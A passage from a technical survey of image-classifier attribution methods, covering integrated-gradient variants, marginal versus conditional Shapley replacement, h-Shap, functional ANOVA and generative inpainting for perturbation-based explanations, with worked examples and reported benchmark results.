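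In 2020, Xu and colleagues compared the scores with boxes around the objects in 9,684 ImageNet photographs. On a measure of how well the scores separate object from background, where 1 is perfect, Blur IG reached 0.738, slightly above IG with a black baseline (0.710) but well below XRAI (0.836), which averages IG scores over segments of the image. They describe Blur IG as better on 141 retinal photographs, where it led IG with a black baseline by only 0.831 to 0.828. On a second measure, the F1 score, all three versions of IG beat Blur IG.

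Later results are mixed too. On ResNet-50, Blur IG did more than twice as well as IG when Murphy and Shrestha ranked pixels by the size of their scores. But they replaced removed pixels with those from a copy of the image blurred by 10 pixels, the same image their Blur IG path starts from, which may have favoured Blur IG. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, compared Blur IG and IG, but not Reveal-IG, on six classifiers. Blur IG did better than IG on three and worse on the other three, for both insertion and deletion. On ResNet101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, Blur IG's insertion result was 0.310, compared with 0.395 for IG.

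Reveal-IG gives the classifier images that are poor by the standard of Xu and colleagues. Blurring a photograph makes it smoother, but a sample from a Gaussian probe is covered in small peaks and dips that the photograph doesn't contain. Murphy and Shrestha average the classifier's output over many samples, so no particular pattern of noise should dominate the scores. But every sample is grainy because they draw each pixel separately, and they list ignoring the correlations between pixels as one of the method's limitations.

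## What it means to treat pixels as independent

"Assuming independence" can mean three things. The first is that the pixels of the reference vary independently of each other, as when Murphy and Shrestha draw each pixel of their noise separately. The second is that a method fills in removed pixels without regard to the pixels it keeps. The third is that a method treats the units inside the network as if their values were unrelated. A method can make one of these assumptions without the others, and they affect the scores differently.

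In a reference made of whole photographs, the pixels vary together. But if we copy part of a fire engine into a picture of a goldfish, the copied pixels are unrelated to the goldfish around them. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, classify KernelSHAP as using this kind of replacement. They list Quantitative Input Influence (QII), an older Shapley method, separately because it draws each feature from its own distribution, so even the replaced pixels are unrelated to each other.

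| Method | Reference pixels independent of each other | Removed pixels independent of kept ones | Network units independent of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients with photographs | No | Yes | No |
| QII | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reveal-IG on images | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rate-distortion, noise fitted pixel by pixel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rate-distortion, noise with 30 joint patterns | No | Yes | No |
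| Conditional replacement | No | No | No |

Information-bottleneck attribution (IBA) doesn't fit the table well because it replaces a network's intermediate values instead of pixels. It treats those values as independent when it measures information.

### Static has no broad patterns

Consider a one-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If every pair of its $n$ pixels has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average brightness is

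$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R) = \frac1n + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\rho.$$

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If the pixels are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of their average is 1/224, or about 0.0045. If every pair of pixels instead has a correlation of 0.3, an illustrative value, it is about 0.55, more than 120 times as large. Images of independent noise therefore all have practically the same average brightness, while photographs range from night scenes to snowfields.

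Treating pixels as independent can change the scores a great deal. Suppose a classifier outputs the square of an image's average brightness, measured relative to the mean, and we explain a photograph of exactly average brightness. The output for this photograph is 0, so by completeness the scores add up to minus the mean output on the reference. Their sum is −0.30 for the correlated reference and −0.00002 for the independent one, although each pixel has the same mean and variance in both.

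Other broad patterns disappear too. In independent noise, the difference in brightness between the top and bottom halves has a standard deviation of only 0.009. In photographs it can be large, because a pixel usually resembles its neighbours more than it resembles pixels far away, and a bright sky can sit above dark ground. (A correlation of 0.3 between every pair wouldn't produce this, since it makes the whole image brighten and darken together.)

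Independent pixel noise has too much fine variation. If two neighbouring pixels with unit variance have a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 1.41 if they are independent. A unit that responds to edges will therefore respond all over the noise.

The toy classifier $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ shows what correlation does to individual scores. For the image $(1,1)$ and a baseline $(a,b)$, the IG score of the first pixel was $(1-a)(1+b)/2$. Now average over references with zero means, unit variances and correlation $\rho$. The averages of $a$ and $b$ are 0 and the average of $ab$ is $\rho$, so

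$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}_1] = \frac{1 - \mathbb{E}[a] + \mathbb{E}[b] - \mathbb{E}[ab]}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2},$$

and the second pixel gets the same. Each score is 1/2 if the reference pixels are independent, 1/4 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0 if they always match. In the last case the product averages 1 over the reference, so an output of 1 is nothing out of the ordinary. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are closer to always matching than to being independent, so independent noise would exaggerate both scores here.

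### Replacement with and without regard to the kept pixels

Let $S$ be the set of pixels to keep. Marginal replacement ignores their values when it fills in the others, whereas conditional replacement uses only fillings that are likely given those values:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Here $X$ is a random image from the data. To see when the two agree, write the conditional version as an integral over the possible values $u$ of the removed pixels:

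$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \int f(x_S, u)\,p(u \mid x_S)\,du.$$

If the removed pixels are independent of the kept ones, $p(u \mid x_S) = p(u)$ and the integral becomes $v_{\text{marg}}(S)$. The removed pixels don't have to be independent of each other, because $p(u)$ is their joint distribution. But Shapley values use every possible set $S$, and if the removed pixels are independent of the kept ones for every $S$, then all the pixels are mutually independent.

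The two forms can yield the same Shapley values even without mutual independence, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's further claim that they always differ. A classifier with a constant output gives zeros under both. A more interesting example is $x_1x_2$ with Gaussian data that have zero means, unit variances and correlation $\rho$. When we keep only the first pixel of the image $(1,1)$, marginal replacement gives an average output of 0 and conditional replacement gives $\rho$. Each pixel's Shapley value is still $(1-\rho)/2$ in both cases, because the two pixels have symmetric roles and the scores have the same sum.

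The symmetry does not hold for the image $(2,1)$. With $\rho = 0.5$, marginal replacement gives both pixels 0.75, while conditional replacement gives the first pixel 1.5 and the second 0. Once we know that the first pixel is 2, we expect the second to be 1, its actual value.

### Which form explains the classifier

Researchers set out the main positions in 2020, when Janzing and colleagues defended the marginal form, Frye and colleagues defended the conditional form, and Chen and colleagues thought the choice should depend on the purpose.

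Janzing and colleagues make a causal argument for treating pixels as independent. An explanation should describe how the model computes its output. The model's input is a list of numbers, and we can set any of them directly, even if they are correlated in the world, so removing a pixel is an intervention on that input. Changing one input by hand doesn't change the others, so there is no reason to condition on them. A pixel the model ignores therefore always scores zero.

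Even if all of that is right, the model's output on the altered images may not mean anything. Frye and colleagues start from this concern. Training constrains a model only on inputs that resemble the data, and marginal replacement produces many that don't. An explanation that depends on the model's outputs for those inputs may describe behaviour that never affects a real prediction. Conditional replacement avoids such inputs if one knows the conditional distribution.

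An example with two pixels shows each side's concern. Suppose the pixels always match in the data, so the only images are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, each with probability 1/2. On each image, all three classifiers below give the same output. We explain $(1,1)$ with Shapley values.

| Classifier | Marginal scores of pixels 1 and 2 | Conditional scores of pixels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
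| Outputs $x_2$ | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Outputs $x_2$, except 9 on the image $(1,-1)$ | 2.5 and −1.5 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The marginal scores correctly identify which pixel each of the first two classifiers reads, while the conditional scores are the same for both classifiers. But in the last row, the marginal scores depend heavily on an image that never occurs. The second pixel gets −1.5, although the classifier outputs that pixel's value on all real data. The deceptive model of reoffending described earlier exploited the same weakness.

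Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditioning can credit a feature the model doesn't use. In their example, a model outputs $y^2$ and never uses $x$. In nearly all the data, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2, but in one rare case both are 5. Knowing that $x = 5$ is therefore enough to infer that $y = 5$ and the output is 25, so each feature is credited with half the difference between 25 and the average output, or 11.25. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature it was designed to leave out.

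They found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The data covered 442 patients and ten features, but the fitted model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven features also had nonzero conditional Shapley values.

They also argue that conditional scores aren't linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models needn't equal the sum of their scores. This objection is weaker because their example changes the list of features. It treats $y^2$ as a function of $y$ alone when explaining it by itself, but treats the sum as a function of both $x$ and $y$. If the list stays the same, conditional expectations are linear in the model, and so are the Shapley values. The example does show that adding a feature the model ignores can halve the score of another feature correlated with it.

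A practical problem may matter more for images. The simplest way to estimate $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is to average the output over training examples that match the input exactly on $S$. If no other example shares any of the input's values, the first feature in an ordering identifies the input and gets all the credit. Averaging over orderings then gives every feature the same score, whatever the model. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would give all ten features equal scores.

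Finding exact matches is nearly as hard with photographs. Three colour values have 16.8 million possible combinations, so in a set of a million photographs, usually only the photograph itself will match on a handful of pixels, and a new photograph may have no match. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting examples as matches if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations on each feature, but the scores changed with the tolerance, and they found no clear way to choose it. Conditional replacement for images therefore needs a model that generates plausible replacement pixels, and that model introduces its own errors.

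*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues reply to these disputes by saying that users have to work out which kind of Shapley value suits their problem. This seems right but incomplete. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital's watermark wants to know which pixels it uses, and conditional scores could spread the credit to any tissue that looks different at that hospital. A pathologist who wants to know which parts of a slide are informative about a disease may want the credit spread this way. But strange outputs on unrealistic images can distort marginal scores even when those scores suit the user's purpose, so the person checking for a watermark still has to worry about the last row of the table.

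### Units that carry the same signal

The faster of the two approximations that Macdonald and colleagues use treats the units in each layer as uncorrelated, which can make the calculated variance badly wrong. Suppose two units both carry the same signal, drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, so its variance is 0. But the approximation squares the weights, 1 and −1, and adds the variances:

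$$1^2 \cdot 1 + (-1)^2 \cdot 1 = 2.$$

If the next layer adds the two units instead, the true variance is 4 and the approximation again gives 2. The approximation can therefore overestimate or underestimate the variance, and this error can also affect the mean after a nonlinearity. A ReLU applied to the difference should output 0, but the approximation gives the difference a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, so it predicts an average output of 0.56.

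Units in the same layer can be correlated even when the pixels are independent, because they often take input from the same pixels. Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent pixels with unit variance. If one unit computes $x_1 + x_2$ and another computes $x_2 + x_3$, their correlation is 0.5. The difference between them has variance 2, but the approximation that treats the units as independent gives 4. In an image network, neighbouring units in the first layer usually share pixels in this way.

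The slower approximation, which tracks 30 patterns of joint variation, can handle the duplicated units. Two identical units stay identical after a ReLU, so the variance of their difference stays 0.

IBA's bit count is an upper bound on the true information, and part of the gap comes from counting shared information more than once. Suppose again that two units carry the same $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ signal, and IBA mixes each of them in equal parts with its own noise. The formula gives 0.64 bits per unit, or 1.28 in total, but the two noisy copies together carry only 0.79 bits about the signal. Of the excess, 0.21 bits comes from counting the shared signal twice, and the other 0.28 comes from the mixture having less variance than the noise.

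A patch of sky may have hundreds of units with nearly the same value, so IBA may overestimate the patch's information more than a detailed object's.

### Regions instead of pixels

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022) argue in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* that perhaps larger regions of an image can be treated as independent even if neighbouring pixels depend on each other too strongly. Their method, h-Shap, divides an image into quadrants and computes their Shapley values, which takes only 16 runs of the network. It drops quadrants whose Shapley values don't exceed a threshold, splits the rest into quadrants again, and continues down to a minimum size. It fills missing regions with the average values of the training images.

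Teneggi and colleagues argue that regions are roughly independent once they are at least as large as the object to be detected. Their synthetic images satisfy this by design, because each contains 10-by-10-pixel shapes drawn independently. The network has to detect whether any of the shapes is a cross. For photographs of blood smears, they argue that a cell in one place doesn't affect what is many pixels away.

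Whether larger regions really are closer to independent depends on how far the correlations reach. If pixels resemble only their near neighbours, distant regions will have little in common. But suppose every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.3, as in the brightness example. The correlation between the average brightness of two quadrants, with $m$ pixels each, is then

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}.$$

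For a 224 by 224 image, $m$ is 12,544 and the correlation is 0.9998. Averaging removes the variation specific to each pixel and leaves the variation they share, so larger regions can depend on each other far more than single pixels do. In a blood smear, the positions of infected cells may well be nearly independent, while the lighting and the stain affect the whole slide. A road scene has even more structure, since a traffic light usually appears alongside a road.

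The formal guarantees of h-Shap depend more on another assumption, that the network outputs 1 whenever at least one unmasked region contains the object and 0 otherwise. Under this assumption, if $k$ regions contain the object, each has a Shapley value of exactly $1/k$. What fills the masked regions hardly matters, as long as the network doesn't detect the object there. The assumption fits a test for malaria much better than a class like "beach", which may depend on several regions together.

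The assumption also fails when regions are too small. In the malaria images, the maps failed at 5 by 5 pixels because the network couldn't recognise a cell from a fragment that small. Larger regions avoid this but give less detail. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between h-Shap's map and the exact pixel-level Shapley values is at least $1/\sqrt{s}$ for a minimum region of $s$ pixels. At one pixel the match is perfect, but at 64 pixels the guaranteed similarity is only 0.125, unless a large share of the image is relevant. The actual similarity may be much higher.

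In the h-Shap paper's tests, the method found the crosses, infected cells and green traffic lights more accurately than the other Shapley methods and ran 10 to 100 times faster. The tasks were chosen to suit the method, and none of the tests varied how strongly the regions depend on each other. The results support using h-Shap to find small objects, but they are weak evidence that regions are independent in general.

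### Functional ANOVA

Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") splits a function into a constant, a part for each input, a part for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

If the inputs are independent, the parts have simple formulas. The constant $f_\emptyset$ is the average output. The main effect $f_i(x_i)$ is the average output given $x_i$, minus that constant. The pair effect $f_{ij}$ is the average output given both inputs, minus the constant and the two main effects. The parts are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $f$. An input's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. For $x_1x_2$ with independent zero-mean inputs, only the pair effect is nonzero, and at $(1,1)$ each pixel gets half of it.

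Herren and colleagues note that one can use these formulas even when the real features are dependent, by computing the averages over an independent distribution. But images drawn from such a distribution look like static. The alternative is to keep the real distribution and weaken the requirement, so that each part must be uncorrelated only with functions of some but not all of its inputs. For example, the pair effect $f_{12}$ must be uncorrelated with every function of $x_1$ alone and every function of $x_2$ alone. This keeps an interaction from including anything that a main effect could explain.

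This version for dependent inputs goes back to Stone in 1994 and Hooker in 2007. In 2026, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, gave explicit building blocks for it when the inputs are continuous. For a set of inputs $S$, each block is a product of polynomials, one per input, divided by the density $p_S$ of those inputs:

$$\xi_S(x) \propto \frac{\prod_{i \in S} \phi_{m_i}(x_i)}{p_S(x_S)}.$$

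When we average $\xi_S$ times a function $g$ of fewer inputs over the data, the density in the average cancels the density in the denominator of $\xi_S$, leaving an ordinary integral of the polynomials times $g$. At least one input in $S$ doesn't appear in $g$, and the polynomial for that input integrates to zero, so the average is zero. We can then fit the blocks' coefficients to the model's outputs by least squares.

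For $x_1x_2$ with Gaussian inputs of correlation $\rho$, we can work out the decomposition by hand. (Gaussians don't satisfy the conditions of the 2026 theorem, but the requirement can be checked directly.) The constant is $\rho$, and the main effects are

$$f_i(x_i) = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x_i^2 - 1).$$

The pair effect is whatever remains. At $(2,1)$ with $\rho = 0.5$, this leads to a third set of scores:

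| Method | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Conditional replacement | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Functional ANOVA for dependent inputs | 1.35 | 0.15 |

The ANOVA scores take the correlation into account but, when the decomposition is unique, still give zero to an input the model ignores. If $f$ uses only $x_2$, putting everything into $f_2$ meets the requirement, so by uniqueness this is the decomposition. The ANOVA scores therefore seem to resolve the dispute between marginal and conditional replacement.

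It works only because Ferrere and colleagues, to guarantee uniqueness, require the density to stay above some positive number for every combination of input values. No image is then impossible, and the model's outputs on the data determine its behaviour everywhere. The two pixels that always match violate this condition. On that data, the functions $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the same, so the decomposition doesn't determine which pixel should get the credit. Photographs are much closer to this case, because nearly all combinations of pixel values look like static, which a camera will practically never produce.

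The number of terms is another obstacle. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the pairs alone would require 11.3 billion terms, even with a single polynomial for each pair. Ferrere and colleagues tested the method on six tables with 8 to 81 columns, where main effects and pairs reproduced 85% to 100% of the variance in the models' predictions. They call these tests a proof of concept and say they have not analysed the statistical accuracy of the estimates.

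The closest thing to an image test is in a companion paper on inputs with a limited number of categories, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026). It explains the probability a network assigns to the digit "3" for 60,000 handwritten digits, with each of the 784 pixels reduced to black or white.

| Building blocks | Share of variance reproduced | Computing time |
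|---|---|---|
| 674 (main effects) | 54% | 10 seconds |
| 2,500 | 77% | 90 seconds |
| 5,000 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 10,000 | 86% | 15 minutes |

The main effects leave almost half of the variance unexplained, which is a reason to include interactions when working with images. Doubling the number of blocks from 5,000 to 10,000 explained only three percentage points more. Ferrere and colleagues looked for interactions only between nearby pixels to keep the search manageable, so some of the missing variance may come from interactions between distant pixels.

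The method doesn't require every combination of values to occur, but without that requirement the decomposition may not be unique. The algorithm considers the building blocks in a fixed order and skips any that the earlier ones already determine. If two pixels always match, it attributes their effect to the one that comes first in the order and nothing to the other. The search would also be far larger for full-colour photographs. With 256 levels for each colour value, the main effects alone could need 38 million building blocks.

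## Filling in missing pixels from the visible ones

Photographs rarely match on even a few pixels, so conditional replacement uses a model to generate the missing ones. The simplest model is a Gaussian fitted to small patches, and the most elaborate are diffusion models, which can replace a seal with convincing ice. More powerful models make more realistic images, but they are also better at restoring the object they should remove.

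### A Gaussian for small patches

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, slide a square window over the image and measure how the prediction changes when the pixels inside it are unknown. Their method, **prediction difference analysis**, replaces those pixels with random draws that depend on a slightly larger square around the window. If $p$ is the probability of the class on the original image and $\tilde p$ is its average over the filled images, the window's score is

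$$\log_2\frac{p}{1-p} - \log_2\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}.$$

Each pixel gets the average score of all the windows that contain it. The method is still occlusion, though with a more careful filling than a grey square, so the scores don't satisfy completeness.

Let $a$ hold the missing pixel values and $b$ the visible ones in the larger square. A Gaussian fitted to image patches has means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, and its covariance matrix splits into blocks, with $\Sigma_{ab}$ holding the covariances between missing and visible values. Given $b$, the missing values are again Gaussian, with mean and covariance

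$$\mu_{a\mid b} = \mu_a + \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}(b - \mu_b), \qquad \Sigma_{a\mid b} = \Sigma_{aa} - \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}\Sigma_{ba}.$$

This is because the remainder after subtracting the predicted mean, $r = a - \mu_{a\mid b}$, has covariance $\Sigma_{ab} - \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}\Sigma_{bb} = 0$ with $b$. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the visible pixels shift the mean of $a$ but don't affect the distribution of $r$, whose covariance is $\Sigma_{a\mid b}$. With one missing pixel, one visible neighbour, zero means, unit variances and a correlation of 0.95, the missing pixel has mean $0.95b$ and standard deviation 0.31 given its neighbour's value, down from a standard deviation of 1 without it.

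Zintgraf and colleagues keep the Gaussian small by assuming that only nearby pixels matter and that the relation between a pixel and its neighbours is the same everywhere in the image. With their usual window of 10 by 10 pixels inside a square of 14 by 14, there are 300 missing colour values and 288 visible ones, so the covariance matrix is 588 by 588. The visible rim is only two pixels wide, and the middle of the window is five pixels from the nearest visible pixel. The second assumption holds less well for brain scans, where the same place always shows the same anatomy. For these scans, also conditioning on a coarse location made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

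With conditional replacement, a window scores highly only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from the pixels around it. Zintgraf and colleagues compared this method with marginal replacement, which copied patches from the same position in other photographs. In their examples, the conditional maps concentrated more on the object, while the marginal maps also highlighted pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

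### Gaussian filling of a bird and its background

Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, found a photograph where the Gaussian failed. VGG19 gave the class "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse, a probability of 0.44. Filling part of the background with the Gaussian lowered this to 0.16, while filling the bird lowered it only to 0.19. On the log-odds scale above, the background scores 2.0 bits and the bird 1.7. Yi and colleagues conclude that the probability fell because the filled image was out-of-distribution, and that the background wasn't important.

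One possible reason is that the covariance $\Sigma_{a\mid b}$ doesn't depend on $b$, so the Gaussian adds as much random variation to a patch of smooth snow as to a patch of long grass. On snow, this variation would look like conspicuous static. We can't tell from a single photograph how often this happens, but it could happen on any smooth background.

Yi and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with PatchSampler, a convolutional network that predicts an 8 by 8 pixel window from the surrounding 24 by 24. For each missing pixel and colour channel, it outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values. Unlike the Gaussian, these distributions can be narrow in a clear sky and wide in foliage. The network gives each value its own distribution, so the draws are independent once the surroundings are fixed, although Yi and colleagues describe the result as a joint distribution over the window.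 If two neighbouring pixels were equally likely to be both black or both white, PatchSampler would make them differ half the time.

Even so, PatchSampler's fillings looked more natural than the Gaussian ones, and filling the background of the ptarmigan photograph no longer changed the output much. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, removing pixels in order of score also lowered the class probability faster with PatchSampler's scores than with the Gaussian's.

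### Searching for a region to keep or remove

A method that fills one small window at a time can miss an object that the classifier would recognise from either half. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, search over whole sets of pixels instead. Their method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability $\theta_i$ of staying in the image. It draws a mask $z$ in which $z_i = 1$ means that pixel $i$ stays, and an inpainting model, a network that fills holes in photographs, supplies the rest. If $s$ is the log odds of the class on the filled image, FIDO can minimise either of two objectives:

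$$L_{\text{preserve}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-s + \lambda\sum_i z_i\Big], \qquad L_{\text{destroy}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[s + \lambda\sum_i (1-z_i)\Big].$$

The first looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, and the second for the smallest region whose removal destroys it. Chang and colleagues print the two penalties swapped, which would make it optimal to keep everything in the first case and remove everything in the second. Masks of zeros and ones have no gradient, so FIDO uses a nearly binary approximation and adjusts $\theta$ over 300 steps. The heat map is the final $\theta$ when preserving the prediction and $1-\theta$ when destroying it.

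Chang and colleagues preferred to look for pixels that preserve a class's score rather than pixels whose removal lowers it. Lowering the score is easy, because almost any odd pattern may raise the score of one of the other 999 classes, as in an adversarial image. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, preferred removal. In 50 photographs of birds, they used the same inpainting model to fill in either the bird or everything else. When it filled in the bird, it produced a plausible background. When it filled in everything else, it put feathers and beaks into the scenery, because it had not been trained to generate a scene around an object. Both objections seem justified, so neither objective is safe.

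Chang and colleagues compared several fillings on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using the preserve objective and a ResNet classifier. The localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the highlighted pixels fails to match the box around the object. The saliency metric crops the photograph to the highlighted box, enlarges the crop and computes

$$\log\max(A, 0.05) - \log p,$$

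where $A$ is the crop's share of the image area and $p$ is the class probability on the crop. It rewards a small crop that the classifier still recognises. Lower is better for both.

| Filling used by FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blurred copy | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
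| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

CA-GAN, the strongest inpainting model, did best on the saliency metric and worst on localisation. A centred box covering half of every photograph had a localisation error of 46.9%, so none of these maps locates objects well. Chang and colleagues reply that FIDO isn't meant to cover the whole object. But CA-GAN may be part of the reason FIDO's regions are so small. If CA-GAN can complete a goose from the head, FIDO doesn't need to keep the body. The saliency metric involves no inpainting, so CA-GAN's good result on it does suggest that the chosen regions contain detail the classifier can use.

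Kolek and colleagues recommend generative filling for the rate-distortion method and propose doing it with an inpainting network that takes the image, the mask and some random numbers. Their usual masks have values between 0 and 1, which would blend the photograph with its filling, so they also describe a version with binary masks, optimised much as in FIDO. They tried inpainting on recordings of musical instruments and maps of radio signals, but used Gaussian noise in their experiments with photographs.

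### Realistic perturbations for LIME

For images, LIME scores superpixels, which are small regions of similar colour. It makes roughly 1,000 copies of the image, each with a random half of the superpixels switched off. By default, LIME fills each switched-off superpixel with its own mean colour, which leaves its outline and much of its appearance intact.

In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) tried to make these images more natural without a generative model. They added noise to the superpixels, blurred them or changed their contrast, since real photographs often have such defects. They also gave more weight to perturbed images that resemble the original according to MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look to people. This isn't strictly conditional replacement, because a blurred superpixel still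 depends on the pixels that LIME is trying to remove.

One study tested whether a vision transformer's explanation for a clean photograph stayed the same for a distorted copy, using 25 photographs and three kinds of distortion. Weighting by MS-SSIM always brought the two explanations closer on average. With the usual weights, matching the perturbation to the distortion, such as blurring superpixels to explain a blurred photograph, did at least as well as standard LIME, but this didn't hold with MS-SSIM. Stability is weak evidence here because if switching off a superpixel barely alters the photograph, all the scores will be close to zero, and so will the differences between them.

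Agarwal and Nguyen used an inpainting model to fill the superpixels instead, a method they called LIME-G. Their freight car example shows why LIME might need this. A grey patch over part of the car lowered the class probability from 0.83 to 0.39, but greying out background superpixels lowered it to 0.003 with the car still visible. They also filled the outlines of 1,000 birds in four ways and counted how many a classifier still recognised.

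| Filling of the bird's outline | Birds still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting removed the bird more thoroughly than blur or grey did. Noise did even better by this measure, but the classifier might also fail on a noisy image because it looks strange.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) introduces the most recent version, LILI. It modifies LIME by filling the missing superpixels with LaMa, a newer inpainting network, and by widening every hole a few pixels to cover scraps of the object left at the edge of a superpixel. In one photograph, the original hole covered three rose hips almost completely, and LaMa redrew all three from the remaining slivers. When the hole was widened, LaMa painted background instead.

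Lindl and colleagues explained the predictions of Inception v3 on ImageNet. Realism is measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the network's internal features on real and perturbed images. A lower distance means more realistic images. Agreement measures how consistently ten runs rank the top ten superpixels, where 1 is complete agreement. For the saliency metric, the table shows the best result among the hole widths they tried.

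| Method | Realism | Saliency metric | Agreement | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, mean colour | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.744 | 0.723 | 9 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.816 | 0.852 | 12 |

The difference in realism is very large, but an inpainting model that restored the original perfectly would score close to zero without removing anything. LIME-G did worse than plain mean colours, so inpainting isn't automatically more realistic. LILI's advantage on the saliency metric is modest compared with the variation among the 100 photographs, half of which fell within a range of about 1.1. The inpainting results could also be chosen from four hole widths, while LIME had one setting. LILI did best when the holes were widened by 3 pixels. Widening them by 8 pixels, which removed an object in one of the examples, gave worse results than not widening them.

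### Redrawn objects

The rose hips illustrate the main problem with generative filling. Suppose that the classifier gives "bird" a probability of $p_1$ when the bird is present and $p_0$ when there is only background. If the generator redraws the bird in a fraction $q$ of its fillings, then removing the bird lowers the average probability by

$$p_1 - \big[q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0\big] = (1-q)(p_1 - p_0).$$

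With $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_0 = 0.05$, the bird scores 0.90 if the generator never redraws it, but only 0.09 if the generator redraws it nine times out of ten. Taking more samples makes the estimate of 0.09 more precise but can't bring the score back to 0.90, because most of the fillings contain a bird.

Sometimes 0.09 is the correct conditional score. If nine in ten real photographs with those surroundings contain a bird, the missing pixels add little to what the rest of the image implies. At other times the score is low because the generator copied feathers left visible in the image. In both cases the classifier may still depend heavily on the bird, so the low score does not show that the bird matters little to the classifier.

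LIME makes redrawing more likely because it removes superpixels at random. If a bird covers four superpixels, only one perturbed image in sixteen is missing all four, and in the rest the inpainting model can use the parts of the bird that are still visible. Better generators also make redrawing more likely. Zintgraf and colleagues expected a stronger model to lower the scores of predictable pixels even further, and they counted this as an improvement. Chang and colleagues rated fillings by how well they restored the class probability after random pixels were removed, which directly rewards redrawing.

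Widening the holes removes leftover scraps of the object, but a generator can still infer a duck from a pond. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026), which explains models that answer questions about images, gives the generator instructions. Another model receives the image with the region masked and lists what should and shouldn't appear there to make the correct answer false. This should keep the generator from redrawing the object, but the filling is then deliberately chosen to change the answer rather than sampled from what is likely given the visible pixels.

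### Inserted objects

A generator can also add an object that wasn't in the original image. Suppose that the missing region is plain grass, and that one filling in ten contains a dog, which lowers the probability of "bird" by 0.6. With a single filling, the grass scores either 0 or 0.6. The average over many fillings is 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.06 after 10 fillings and 0.02 after 100. Averaging keeps one rare dog from determining the score, but it doesn't correct a generator that draws dogs too often. If only one real photograph in a hundred had a dog there, the correct score would be 0.006, but the average would still approach 0.06.

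Repeated sampling also requires a model that can produce different fillings. CA-GAN returns only one filling per mask, although FIDO gets some variety by drawing new masks. Yi and colleagues got slightly worse results with CA-GAN than with PatchSampler, and they attribute this to the lack of sampling. That explanation is doubtful, since their maps hardly changed when they took two samples per window instead of eight.

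In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a text-guided image generator, to test a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. When they replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found no seals in 36 of 44 photographs, which is good evidence that it responds to the animals themselves.

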